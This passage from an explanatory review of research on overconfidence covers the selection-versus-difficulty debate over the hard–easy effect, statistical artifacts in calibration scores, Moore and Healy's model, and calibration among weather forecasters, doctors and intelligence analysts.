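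They also reinterpreted the second experiment by Koriat and colleagues, in which people wrote down reasons for or against their answers. According to their theory, the cue that decides an answer is already a supporting reason, so writing it down should not change people's confidence. Someone who has to write a contradicting reason keeps searching until they find a cue that favors the other answer. Their confidence falls if the very next cue does so, but rises if they find more supporting cues first. When the next cue is equally likely to favor either answer, these changes roughly cancel out.

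Koriat and colleagues found a small, non-significant fall in overconfidence, which is close to this prediction, and a later study by Fischhoff and MacGregor found no effect. But Koriat and colleagues also found a significant improvement in calibration, so the evidence does not rule out one-sided thinking.

### Juslin's ecological model

Peter Juslin at Uppsala University developed a similar theory at about the same time. Gigerenzer and colleagues learned only after finishing their paper that Juslin had drawn random samples of questions from several familiar topics and found overall overconfidence close to zero. His 1993 doctoral thesis set out what he called an ecological model of confidence, and he published another study with random samples in 1994. The two projects were not entirely separate by then, because Juslin spent 1994 as a postdoctoral researcher with Gigerenzer in Chicago, according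 to his university page.

Juslin's model makes the same central prediction, that confidence should be about the same on selected and random questions but accuracy should be lower on the selected ones. In 1993 he examined difficulty by making some question sets harder with less familiar content instead of misleading questions. People were well calibrated on both the hard and the easy sets, and there was no hard–easy effect.

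Unfamiliar content need not cause overconfidence. Suppose a person has usable cues on nine questions in ten, and those cues are right 80% of the time. The person guesses on the rest, so mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. If the content is less familiar and cues are usable on only half the questions, both fall to 65%. The person remains calibrated on the harder set by saying "50%" more often.

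### What the theory assumes and where it should fail

The theory assumes that people have learned how often their cues are right. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this "a bold assumption". They defend it with research suggesting that people need little effort to register how often things happen, and they apply it to the average of a group, since individuals may have learned odd things. The assumption is most plausible for topics people meet often, such as German cities for German students. It should fail where people have little experience, where their experience was unrepresentative, or where the world has changed since they learned the cues.

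Griffin and Tversky found that people were overconfident about randomly drawn pairs of US states, especially when judging which had the higher graduation rate. A defender of the theory can reply that people may never have learned which facts about a state predict its graduation rate. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any overconfidence on randomly chosen questions can be attributed to badly learned cues. A fair test needs a separate measure of what people have learned.

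Another difficulty is that a random sample has to come from the right reference class. Hoffrage and Hertwig write that when Hoffrage and his colleagues ran the 1991 experiments, they did not realize how much a cue's validity depends on the cutoff for the class. The football cue is right about 90% of the time among the 65 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but only 65% of the time among the 16 with more than 300,000.

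The set of cities that questions are drawn from also affects overconfidence. Hoffrage asked Austrian students which of two US cities was larger. Ten students saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They were right 72.3% of the time, with a mean confidence of 70.7%. Another ten saw random pairs of cities with more than 400,000 inhabitants. They were right only 61.5% of the time, but their mean confidence was 73.6%, so they were overconfident by 12.1 points. These groups were small, but the difference was similar in four more groups for which Hoffrage controlled how the cities were paired.

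A likely reason is that people recognize more of the bigger cities and so feel more confident, even though recognizing a name is a weaker clue to size when most of the cities are large. Both samples were random, but only one produced calibrated confidence. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they do not know how an experimenter can identify the right reference class.

The theory also does not imply that people will be calibrated on every task outside a quiz, because real tasks can be a selected sample too. A specialist may have learned on ordinary patients but now see mainly those whose symptoms misled another doctor. Cues that worked on the ordinary patients will then be wrong more often, just as the capital cue is wrong more often in a quiz full of cities larger than Canberra.

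The choice of questions can affect discrimination, meaning how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, as well as overconfidence. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, analysed 16 experiments with two-option questions. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on questions that most people got right, but with lower accuracy on questions that most people got wrong. People get most random questions on familiar topics right, so they appear able to tell which of their answers are correct. Koriat concludes that this reflects the mix of questions and not a general ability. If most of the questions were misleading, people's most confident answers could be the ones most likely to be wrong.

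## The view that the hard–easy effect is largely statistical

In the 1990s, some researchers argued that random error, together with the way psychologists calculate overconfidence, would produce much of the hard–easy effect even in an unbiased judge. If so, that much of the effect doesn't need to be explained by how people weigh evidence, as Griffin and Tversky proposed, or by how test-makers choose questions, as Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed.

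### One set of data, two conclusions

Psychologists had two well-supported findings that seemed to contradict each other. In studies of how people revise their opinions, researchers worked out the correct probability of each event and found that the probabilities people gave were too moderate, which looked like underconfidence. Calibration studies instead group answers by stated confidence, and in those people's probabilities were too extreme, which looked like overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data.

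A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. A judge takes a quiz with 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, and has a 60% chance of getting each hard question right and a 90% chance for each easy one. The judge reports 60% confidence when a question seems hard and 90% when it seems easy, but mistakes one kind for the other a fifth of the time.

| Answers grouped together | Mean confidence | Correct |
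|---|---|---|
| All answers given with 90% confidence | 90% | 84% |
| All answers given with 60% confidence | 60% | 66% |
| All easy questions | 84% | 90% |
| All hard questions | 66% | 60% |
| Whole quiz | 75% | 75% |

Grouping the answers by confidence shows that the judge's most confident answers are overconfident, because they include answers to 20 hard questions. Grouping them by difficulty shows that the judge is underconfident on the easy questions, because it gave 20 of those a rating of only 60%. The rows for easy and hard questions show a hard–easy effect, with an overconfidence score of +0.06 on the hard questions and −0.06 on the easy ones, even though the judge has no overall tendency to give ratings that are too high or too low.

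In Erev and colleagues' model, too, each judgment starts out accurate and is then disturbed by random error. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) write in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* that the error can enter both when people form an opinion and when they turn it into a number. In a study they describe, everyone judged from the same information, and averaging the estimates of up to 60 people improved calibration but hardly improved resolution. One would expect this if averaging mainly cancelled out random error.

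Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) replied in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* that the overconfidence score is the same however the researcher groups the answers. The score is zero for the invented judge either way, and grouping cannot explain a score well above zero for a real group of people. This is a good defence of overconfidence on a whole quiz, but not of the hard–easy effect, which is a comparison between quizzes. Brenner and colleagues called that effect "hardly surprising", since one would expect it on purely statistical grounds.

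Two of the researchers behind the error model also found overconfidence that random error could not fully explain. In *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) worked out how much overconfidence random error alone would produce in a calibrated judge, and found clearly more than that in a new study.

### The ends of the confidence scale

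Juslin and colleagues distinguished three ways a hard–easy effect can arise without bias. One comes from the limits of the confidence scale. On a two-option quiz, the scale runs from 50% to 100%, so people who get half the questions right can't look underconfident, and people who get them all right can't look overconfident.

Random slips push confidence away from the ends of the 50% to 100% scale. Someone who is certain can slip only downward, and may carelessly mark 90%, while someone who is guessing can slip only upward, and may mark 60%. Slips therefore lower mean confidence on easy quizzes, where people are often certain, and raise it on hard ones. In the extreme case, people spread their ratings evenly over the scale whatever the question. Their mean confidence is then always 75%, so they are overconfident on any quiz where they get less than 75% right and underconfident on any where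 they get more. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that overconfidence gave way to underconfidence at about 75% correct.

To see how much slips could matter, Juslin and colleagues fitted an error model to almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. The best fit had an error variance of 0.02, so a typical slip was about 14 percentage points. These slips would by themselves produce an overconfidence score of about +0.06 on a quiz where people got half the questions right and −0.06 on one where they got them all right. The model fitted the data very closely, but this doesn't prove that the error was random. Merkle (2009) points out in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* that the model's error term can also absorb systematic biases.

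### Accuracy on both sides of the comparison

To look for a hard–easy effect, researchers usually plot the overconfidence score against the proportion correct. But the proportion correct is also part of the score, so a run of lucky answers makes a quiz look easier and the person look underconfident.

Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented cases, which could be four people or four topics.

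| Case | True accuracy | Mean confidence | Luck | Observed accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | +5 points | 80% | −0.05 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | −5 points | 70% | +0.05 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | +5 points | 80% | −0.05 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | −5 points | 70% | +0.05 |

In this example, everyone is perfectly calibrated in the long run and all cases are equally hard. But observed accuracy and the overconfidence score have a correlation of −1, the strongest hard–easy effect possible. In real data, mean confidence also contains some error, which weakens the correlation, but it stays negative as long as that error is independent of the error in observed accuracy.

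Accuracy usually has the larger error, partly because it depends on which questions happen to be on the quiz. A person may use the same cue for many questions, and a test-maker may by chance pick unusually many questions on which that cue fails.

Klayman and colleagues published a simple remedy in 1999. The researcher splits the questions in two and measures difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that the same luck doesn't affect both measurements. When Juslin and colleagues did this with their own data and also corrected for the ends of the scale, most of the hard–easy effect disappeared.

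### Regression

When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. The children of very tall parents, for example, are usually tall but not as tall as their parents. Likewise, people's confidence is usually low on their worst topics, but not as low as their accuracy.

Some of this regression comes from measurement error and would shrink if people answered more questions, but some would remain. The judge who confuses easy and hard questions would still be overconfident by 0.06 on the hard ones after answering a million of them.

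Juslin and colleagues accept that this lasting regression is more genuine than the other statistical effects, but they doubt that it shows a bias in how people search for evidence. If people are overconfident because they look only for reasons that support their answer, they would have to start looking for reasons against it once a quiz became easy enough. This is a strong objection to explanations based on one-sided search, but a weaker one to Griffin and Tversky's account, which also predicts underconfidence on easy questions. Regression also doesn't rule out a psychological cause, since the noise may come from memory.

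### Merkle's derivation

Merkle showed algebraically how hard it is to avoid the effect. Let d be the proportion correct on a test and f the mean confidence, so that the overconfidence score is f − d. Someone takes a series of tests, and the researcher works out the covariance between accuracy and the score. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, so a hard–easy effect is a negative covariance. It equals:

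cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

The first term on the right is at most the standard deviation of d times the standard deviation of f, so the whole expression is negative whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does.

A very bad judge easily meets this condition. Merkle mentions the occasional student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. If the student's ratings are unrelated to the questions, the first term is zero, leaving only minus the variance of accuracy.

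Even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect. Suppose a judge has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and always states 75% confidence. On tests of ten questions, the judge will sometimes get nine right and look underconfident by 0.15, and sometimes get six right and look overconfident by 0.15. The tests with low scores seem harder only because the judge had bad luck on them.

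Merkle then considered a more realistic judge, who knows the true chance t of being right on each question but reports it with a random error of variance σ². For tests of K questions drawn from the same pool, the variances are:

var(d) = [average of t(1 − t) + var(t)] / K

var(f) = [σ² + var(t)] / K

The quantity t(1 − t) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome. The other terms in the two variances are the same, so confidence varies less than accuracy whenever σ² is smaller than the average of t(1 − t).

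If the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, that average is about 0.167. The errors in the judge's reports would need a standard deviation of about 41 points before confidence varied as much as accuracy. Published estimates of σ² range from 0.015 to 0.03, which correspond to standard deviations of about 12 to 17 points. Merkle also tried a pool in which many questions were either pure guesses or certainties, as they often are in real quizzes, and the threshold was still 0.145. Error below the threshold is sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so a judge above it could still show the effect. Merkle found that the threshold fell to realistic levels of error only on tests where the judge was nearly certain about every question.

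Merkle concluded that the effect does not help distinguish good judges from bad ones or choose between theories of confidence. The algebra applies to any judge, including a language model. It also makes the reversals of the hard–easy effect that Gigerenzer and colleagues cited weaker evidence for their theory, because a few pairs of tests can go the other way even when the general trend across many tests is downward.

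However, the derivation mainly concerns the direction of the effect rather than its size. Merkle assumed for simplicity that the tests differed in difficulty only by chance. If a perfect judge instead took one test of 1,000 questions on an easy topic and another of 1,000 on a hard topic, luck would nearly average out, and both scores would usually be within about three points of zero. Luck would not explain scores of +15 points on the hard test and −5 on the easy one.

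### Estimating a score from imperfect information

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, offered a different reason why an unbiased person would overrate their performance on hard tasks. They began by separating three things that researchers had called overconfidence:

- Overestimation is thinking that you did better than you did.
- Overplacement is thinking that you did better compared with other people than you did.
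- Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, for example by giving 90% ranges that contain the right answer only half the time.

A two-option question can't separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur overrates both their chance of being right and the accuracy of their knowledge. Moore and Healy therefore asked people about their total score on a quiz.

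Their theory is that people combine what they expected before the quiz with their impression of how it went. Because the impression is unreliable, it makes sense to give the earlier expectation some weight. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, determines how much weight each should get.

Suppose Ann expects everyone to score about 5 out of 10. She believes scores vary because quizzes differ in difficulty (variance 4) and people differ in skill and luck (variance 4). Her impression of her own score also has some error (variance 2), so the total variance is 10. When she estimates her own score, she gives her expectation a weight of 2/10, the share due to error, and her impression the other 8/10. When she estimates other people's scores, her impression is evidence only about the quiz's difficulty, so she gives it a weight of 4/10 and her expectation the other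 6/10.

The quiz turns out to be hard. Ann and everyone else score 2, and her impression is that she scored 2.

Ann's estimate of her own score = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6

Ann's estimate of the others' average = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8

She overestimates her score by 0.6 points but thinks she scored 1.2 points lower than the others. If everyone had scored 8, she would have guessed 7.4 for herself and 6.2 for the others, so she would have underestimated her score and overplaced herself. In both cases she has made the best possible use of her information. Moore and Healy don't claim that people do this arithmetic exactly. Their predictions only require people's estimates to fall between what they expected and what they experienced.

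To test the theory, they gave 82 people 18 ten-question quizzes, of which six were easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, people gave a probability for every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. More accurate estimates earned them more money.

| Quizzes | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
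| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The results went in the predicted directions. The people who were least sure of their scores also underestimated most on easy quizzes and overestimated most on hard ones, as they would if they relied more on their expectations. But scores on the hard quizzes were so low that few people could have underestimated them by much, so the bottom of the scale may have caused some of the overestimation there.

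The theory does not explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. On average, people said they were 90.5% confident that their ranges contained the true score, but the ranges contained it only 73.1% of the time. Random error may also account for part of this gap. Juslin and colleagues report that it explained most of the extra overconfidence in an earlier study of such ranges, though a modest bias remained.

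### What a statistical cause means for someone relying on the judge

The three statistical sources differ in how much they harm anyone who has to act on a judge's confidence. Overconfidence that appears on one test only because of bad luck will probably be gone on the next, but slips at the ends of the scale and lasting regression will produce the same gap between confidence and accuracy on every new set of hard tasks.

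The judge who confuses easy and hard questions has an overconfidence score of zero on the mixed quiz. On hard questions alone, the judge's mean confidence is 66%, but only 60% of the answers are right. The gap is wider for someone who acts only on the hard questions the judge rates at 90%, because that rating is always a mistake on a hard question and the chance of a right answer is still 60%.

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues that rational people can often be expected to be miscalibrated, so researchers should compare people with what a rational person would do on the same test instead of with perfect calibration. A judge could pass that comparison and still report too much confidence on hard tasks. To correct for this, a user needs a record of how the judge does on tasks of that difficulty, which a good score on a mixed quiz does not provide.

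## Whether question selection matters once difficulty is equal

When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked students about random pairs of German cities in 1991, overconfidence almost vanished. But those questions were also much easier. In the first experiment, the students got 72% of them right, against 53% of the general-knowledge questions. Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the hard–easy effect could account for the whole difference in overconfidence.

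The effects of question selection and difficulty are hard to separate because misleading questions are also hard. A fair test needs to compare either a random set with a selected set of equal difficulty, or random sets that differ in difficulty.

### Overconfidence on hard random questions

The critics mostly relied on hard questions. Griffin and Tversky had found overconfidence on randomly drawn pairs of US states, and Juslin and colleagues describe a burst of later studies that found it on other difficult sets. One was by Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996), who favored a model in which people sort their feeling of certainty into confidence levels using cutoffs that they don't adjust enough when the questions get harder. Under that model, hard questions should produce overconfidence even when nobody has selected them.

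The overconfidence that Budescu, Wallsten and Au reported in 1997 is harder to explain away because it exceeded what random error alone would produce. In a commentary the same year, Gideon Keren wrote that enough studies had shown overconfidence "even when items were carefully sampled in a random manner". Keren also thought there was enough evidence to reject the claim that overconfidence is entirely a statistical artifact.

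Supporters of the selection theory also found problems with it. Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1997), in *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, reviewed 25 tasks with representative questions from their own laboratory. They found overconfidence close to zero on most topics, but also a moderate hard–easy effect across topics, which the original theory did not allow for. They kept the theory's main idea and added two kinds of random error. People may misjudge a cue's reliability because they learned it from a limited number of cases, and they may slip when turning their confidence into a number. Either error would produce such an effect.

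All this evidence counts against the claim that random sampling always removes overconfidence, but it does not show that selection makes no difference. People could be overconfident on hard, randomly chosen questions and even more overconfident on selected questions that are just as hard.

### The review of 130 data sets

To compare the two, Juslin and colleagues gathered the data available to them in June 1998. They included a data set if it met four conditions:

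- People chose between two answers and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.
- The questions tested general knowledge, not knowledge from people's professions.
- No experimental treatment, such as an attempt to reduce overconfidence or change people's mood, had a significant effect on the results.
- The study gave both the proportion correct and the overconfidence score, or enough data to work them out.

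A question set counted as representative only if the researchers explicitly reported defining a population and drawing from it at random. Every other set counted as selected, even if the researchers just didn't describe how they chose the questions. Some of the "selected" sets may therefore have been close to random, which would make the effect of selection look smaller than it is.

| Average across data sets | Selected (95 sets) | Representative (35 sets) |
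|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Proportion correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence score | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Size of the score, ignoring its sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The last row shows that most of the representative sets had no statistically significant bias, so their average of 0.01 did not come merely from large errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

The selection theory predicts equal confidence and unequal accuracy, as in the first two rows. But the same pattern would appear if people failed to notice that the selected questions were harder, so these averages do not refute Griffin and Tversky's objection.

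Juslin and colleagues therefore matched the sets for difficulty. Twelve of the representative sets had less than 70% correct. For each of these, they took every selected set with the same proportion correct to two decimal places, 29 in all. Both groups averaged 65% correct. The mean overconfidence score was 0.10 for the selected sets and 0.05 for the representative ones, each with a margin of error of 0.02.

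Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is equal. But the hard representative sets still had a score of 0.05, half the score of the selected sets, so selection does not explain all the overconfidence on hard quizzes.

Statistical effects may explain much of what remains. Taking the 12 hardest of 35 random sets favors those that happened to include unusually many misleading questions. Slips at the ends of the confidence scale also raise the score. Under the error model that Juslin and colleagues fitted to their own data, slips alone would produce a score of nearly 0.03 at 65% correct. Neither effect is likely to explain the gap between selected and representative sets, because slips should affect both kinds and extra misleading questions in the random sets would make the gap smaller.

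The matching cannot rule out other differences between the studies. The reviewers supported the selection theory, and about half of the representative sets came from their own laboratory. Swedish participants were more common in the representative sets and American participants in the selected ones. Juslin and colleagues checked for this and found a significant effect of selection among both Swedes and non-Swedes. They still advised caution about inferring cause and effect, since the studies varied in many ways.

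### How much of the hard–easy effect remains

Across the review, overconfidence rose as accuracy fell. The slope was −0.72 for selected question sets and −0.53 for representative ones, so when accuracy was 10 percentage points lower, overconfidence was about 7 points higher on selected sets and 5 points higher on representative ones. At 50% correct, the fitted lines give overconfidence scores of 0.20 for selected sets and 0.12 for representative ones. The lines meet at roughly 90% correct, so selection seems to matter most on hard quizzes.

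These slopes include the statistical effects of luck and of slips at the ends of the scale. Juslin and colleagues corrected for these effects only in the 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, which they had on hand.

| The laboratory's own 17 representative sets | Slope | Margin of error | Variance in overconfidence explained by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | −0.63 | 0.31 | 51% |
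| Corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 | 0.31 | 31% |
| Corrected for luck | −0.42 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 | 0.27 | 6% |

After both corrections, the predicted score is only 0.03 at 50% correct and −0.06 at 100%. The remaining slope is not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true slope could be as steep as −0.47. The margin should probably be even wider, because the researchers used each set twice, swapping the half that measured difficulty with the half that measured overconfidence. They also warned that errors could build up when one correction is applied on top of another.

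Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) got a similar result in *Overconfidence*, using the same split-half method on questions from eight topics. According to Juslin and colleagues, Klayman's team found no significant hard–easy effect after correcting for luck.

Juslin and colleagues also plotted overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy. Overconfidence did not reliably rise or fall with confidence for either the representative or the selected question sets. It was scattered around zero for the representative sets, and positive and roughly constant for the selected sets. This comparison is more useful to someone who has to rely on a judge, because they know the judge's confidence beforehand but not how many answers will be right.

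### Hoffrage's two attempts to separate sampling from difficulty

A more direct test is to draw two sets of questions in the same way and make one harder. If the selection theory is right, people should be calibrated on both. Ulrich Hoffrage, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, tried this twice in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He describes both attempts in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (2011).

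In the first study, 56 people, mainly students at the University of Konstanz, compared the populations of 100 pairs of German cities and 100 pairs of US cities. Hoffrage drew the pairs at random from the 75 largest cities in each country and matched them by rank, so if one German pair had the 10th and 40th largest German cities, one US pair had the 10th and 40th largest US cities. He expected the US questions to be much harder for Germans, but they were equally easy.

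In the second, 100 students at the University of Salzburg compared pairs from a list of 286 famous people. They judged who was born earlier, which is easy for a pair like Plato and Einstein, and who lived longer, which is much harder.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cities | 79.5% | 75.7% | 3.8 points |
| US cities | 72.3% | 76.0% | −3.7 points |
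| Who was born earlier | 76.8% | 73.5% | 3.3 points |
| Who lived longer | 62.3% | 57.1% | 5.2 points |

The second attempt did make one set harder. Accuracy was 16 points lower on the questions about age, but overconfidence was only 1.9 points higher, which was barely significant. The review's uncorrected slope for representative sets predicts a difference of about 9 points. The students noticed that the age questions were harder and lowered their confidence by nearly as much as their accuracy fell. This is good evidence against the idea that difficulty alone makes people very overconfident, although the students were slightly overconfident on both sets.

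In the first attempt, which failed, the two sets of cities were equally hard and Hoffrage had drawn them in the same way, so neither difficulty nor selection can explain why overconfidence differed by 7.5 points. Overconfidence was higher on the German cities for 48 of the 56 participants. Participants knew more about these cities and felt surer of their answers, but they were not right more often.

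They did so well on the US cities partly because they had never heard of many of them. Larger cities tend to be better known, so when someone recognizes only one of two cities, picking that one is often right. Hoffrage's colleague Anton Kühberger suggested this explanation, which became known as the recognition heuristic.

Familiarity had a similar effect in Hoffrage's later experiment, in which Austrian students judged which of two US cities was larger. When they had heard of neither city, they were right 56.5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 55.9%. When they recognized both names but knew nothing else about the cities, they were right just as often, but their mean confidence was 65.7%. Recognizing both names doesn't help someone tell which city is larger, yet it seems to have made the students more confident.

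The results for German cities also count against an argument in the 2000 review. Juslin and colleagues proposed that overconfidence on sets where people get more than 75% right would be clear evidence of a bias in thinking, because statistical effects push those scores toward underconfidence. They found no study with significant overconfidence on a representative set in this range. Hoffrage's German set was just inside the range, and 39 of the 56 participants were overconfident, a split that would rarely happen by chance.

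### What the dispute changed

The score from a selected quiz is no longer good evidence of how overconfident people are in general. Even Kahneman and Tversky conceded that selecting questions can inflate measured overconfidence. But such scores continued to influence other fields. In *Measuring overconfidence*, Olsson (2014) notes that writers on business and finance often cite psychological studies of overconfidence to explain why start-ups fail and investors are too sure of themselves. Olsson, who also co-wrote the 2000 review, argues that statistical artifacts can explain many apparent cases of overconfidence.

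The selection theory also narrowed when Hoffrage and Hertwig concluded that random sampling removes overconfidence only if the questions come from the reference class in which people learned their cues.

The review went further and argued that a small hard–easy effect would refute Griffin and Tversky's theory about the strength and weight of evidence. A small effect would remove much of the support that the theory gets from quizzes, but the theory also rests on Griffin and Tversky's experiments with spun coins, which the review does not address.

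The selection argument is also weaker against experiments that give everyone the same questions. Koriat and colleagues had some people write down a reason against their answer, and Sieck and colleagues had some people rate each option separately. A misleading set of questions could make everyone overconfident, but it would not by itself explain why one group was less overconfident than another. These experiments are therefore better evidence of one-sided thinking than a high overconfidence score.

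Anyone who wants to generalize from a quiz needs to know more than its overconfidence score:

- **Where the questions came from.** The tester should name the reference class, including any cutoff, and say how they drew the questions. "Random" is not enough, because a random sample of the 83 largest German cities is a biased sample of the 500 largest. Hoffrage and Hertwig suggest using a small, complete class where possible, such as all the countries in Africa.
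- **Accuracy and mean confidence.** A score of 0.10 is typical of a selected quiz on which people get 65% right. On one where they get 85% right, it would be surprising, since the review's fitted line predicts slight underconfidence there.
- **Accuracy on each question.** Koriat sampled questions across the whole range, from ones that nobody got right to ones that everybody did. Confidence was high at both ends and lower in the middle. A quiz with few questions that most people get wrong cannot show whether low confidence would warn of such errors.
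- **Results for each topic.** If Hoffrage had reported one score for all 200 city questions, overconfidence on the German cities and underconfidence on the US ones would have cancelled out almost exactly, and the participants would have looked perfectly calibrated.

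## Whether people's quiz calibration carries over to real judgments

Weather forecasters and doctors both judge probabilities at work, but studies have found forecasters very well calibrated and doctors very poorly calibrated. The book *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, compares a study of each. When the forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain for the next day, it rained almost 90% of the time. When the doctors gave a 90% chance that a patient had pneumonia, only about 15% of those patients had it.

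On the selected quizzes that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, people were overconfident by nine points on average. Using that figure to predict how these two professions would do at work would have given the wrong answer for both.

### Feedback, repetition and base rates

The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed results from working and experimental forecasting programmes. They concluded that forecasters could give calibrated probabilities (meteorologists call them "reliable") for both rain and temperature. Gideon Keren reported in 1987 that expert bridge players were also very well calibrated when judging whether a contract would be made, and did better than less expert players.

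*Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) cites weather forecasters and bridge players as evidence that extensive practice with immediate, clear feedback reduces overconfidence. A forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained, and a bridge player knows within minutes whether the contract was made. Most people get much worse feedback. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies, but a trial verdict may come years later and is weak evidence of whether the suspect lied when arrested. Doctors also get unclear feedback because they treat the illnesses they diagnose. If a patient diagnosed with pneumonia recovers on antibiotics, the doctor may never learn whether the diagnosis was right.

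Base rates could also matter. Suppose a set of symptoms is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. In a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, 86% of those with the symptoms have it. In a clinic where 3% have pneumonia, the figure is 16%. A doctor who considered only how closely the symptoms matched pneumonia would give the same probability in both clinics.

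*The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Griffin, 2002) examines how well explanations from Kahneman and Tversky's research tradition account for experts' predictions outside the laboratory. One pattern it describes is overprediction, in which people's probabilities are always higher than the frequency of the event. This is different from overconfidence. A doctor who gives a 90% chance of disease when the true figure is 15% is both overpredicting and overconfident. But a doctor who says 20% when the true figure is 3% is overpredicting and underconfident, since the doctor is only 80% sure the patient is healthy when the true figure is 97%.

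Neglect of base rates does not explain the results of the best-known pneumonia study very well, though. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) studied physicians treating patients at an outpatient clinic. The physicians overestimated the chance of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to which symptoms were most informative and appeared to use base rates correctly. They may have given high probabilities for some other reason, such as the danger of missing a case.

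Doctors also overestimated disease in a later survey, reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*. Attending physicians put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, compared with 3% to 9% in the scientific literature. They put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, compared with 46% to 65%. The physicians were judging written scenarios, so the survey was a kind of quiz, and in this case doctors overestimated disease both in the quiz and in the clinic.

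Weather forecasters have fast feedback, constant repetition and good records of how often it rains, so comparing them with doctors cannot show which of the three matters most.

### Three sets of judgments about world affairs

Research on security and foreign affairs allows a closer comparison, since there are quiz answers, tournament forecasts and working forecasts on similar subjects.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials took a quiz in which they estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering "50%".

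The tournament forecasts come from a competition sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of volunteers' forecasts on questions such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines forecasts that analysts made as part of their job, drawn from about six years of internal reports from part of the Canadian government's intelligence assessment unit. The analysts had given numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, and outside experts checked what had happened.

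| | Officials' survey | Tournament | Intelligence reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,894 officials | 2,860 volunteers | 15 analysts |
| Judgments | 63,130 | 494,552 | 1,514 |
| Subject | Mostly current facts | Future events | Future events |
| Effort | One survey | Often several hours a week | Research, with review by a manager |
| Result | Statements given 90% were true 57% of the time | Mean confidence 65.4%, correct 63.3% | Overconfidence score of −0.076 |

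The difference may come from the choice of questions, since only the questions about current facts could have been picked for their surprising answers. However, the officials were even more overconfident about the 2,546 forecasts in their survey than about the facts. Friedman warns that the forecasts may have been harder, but the result still counts against the idea that the officials looked overconfident only because the questions were misleading.

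The tournament's organizers also chose difficult questions, avoiding events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance. Yet the volunteers were overconfident by only about two points. They could update their forecasts as news came in, they regularly saw their scores, and they had an incentive to skip questions they knew little about. Even so, forecasts they made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. Volunteers who had spent more years in the tournament, and so had received more feedback, were no better calibrated.

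The intelligence analysts may have been underconfident because their questions were easy. About 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and for a quiz with the same share of right answers, the fitted lines in Juslin and colleagues' review also predict underconfidence, with a score of around −0.11.

Mandel and Barnes argue against this explanation. The analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that experts had rated harder (a median of −0.106) than on those rated easier (−0.044), which is the opposite of the hard–easy effect. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely", again reports underconfidence and finds no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

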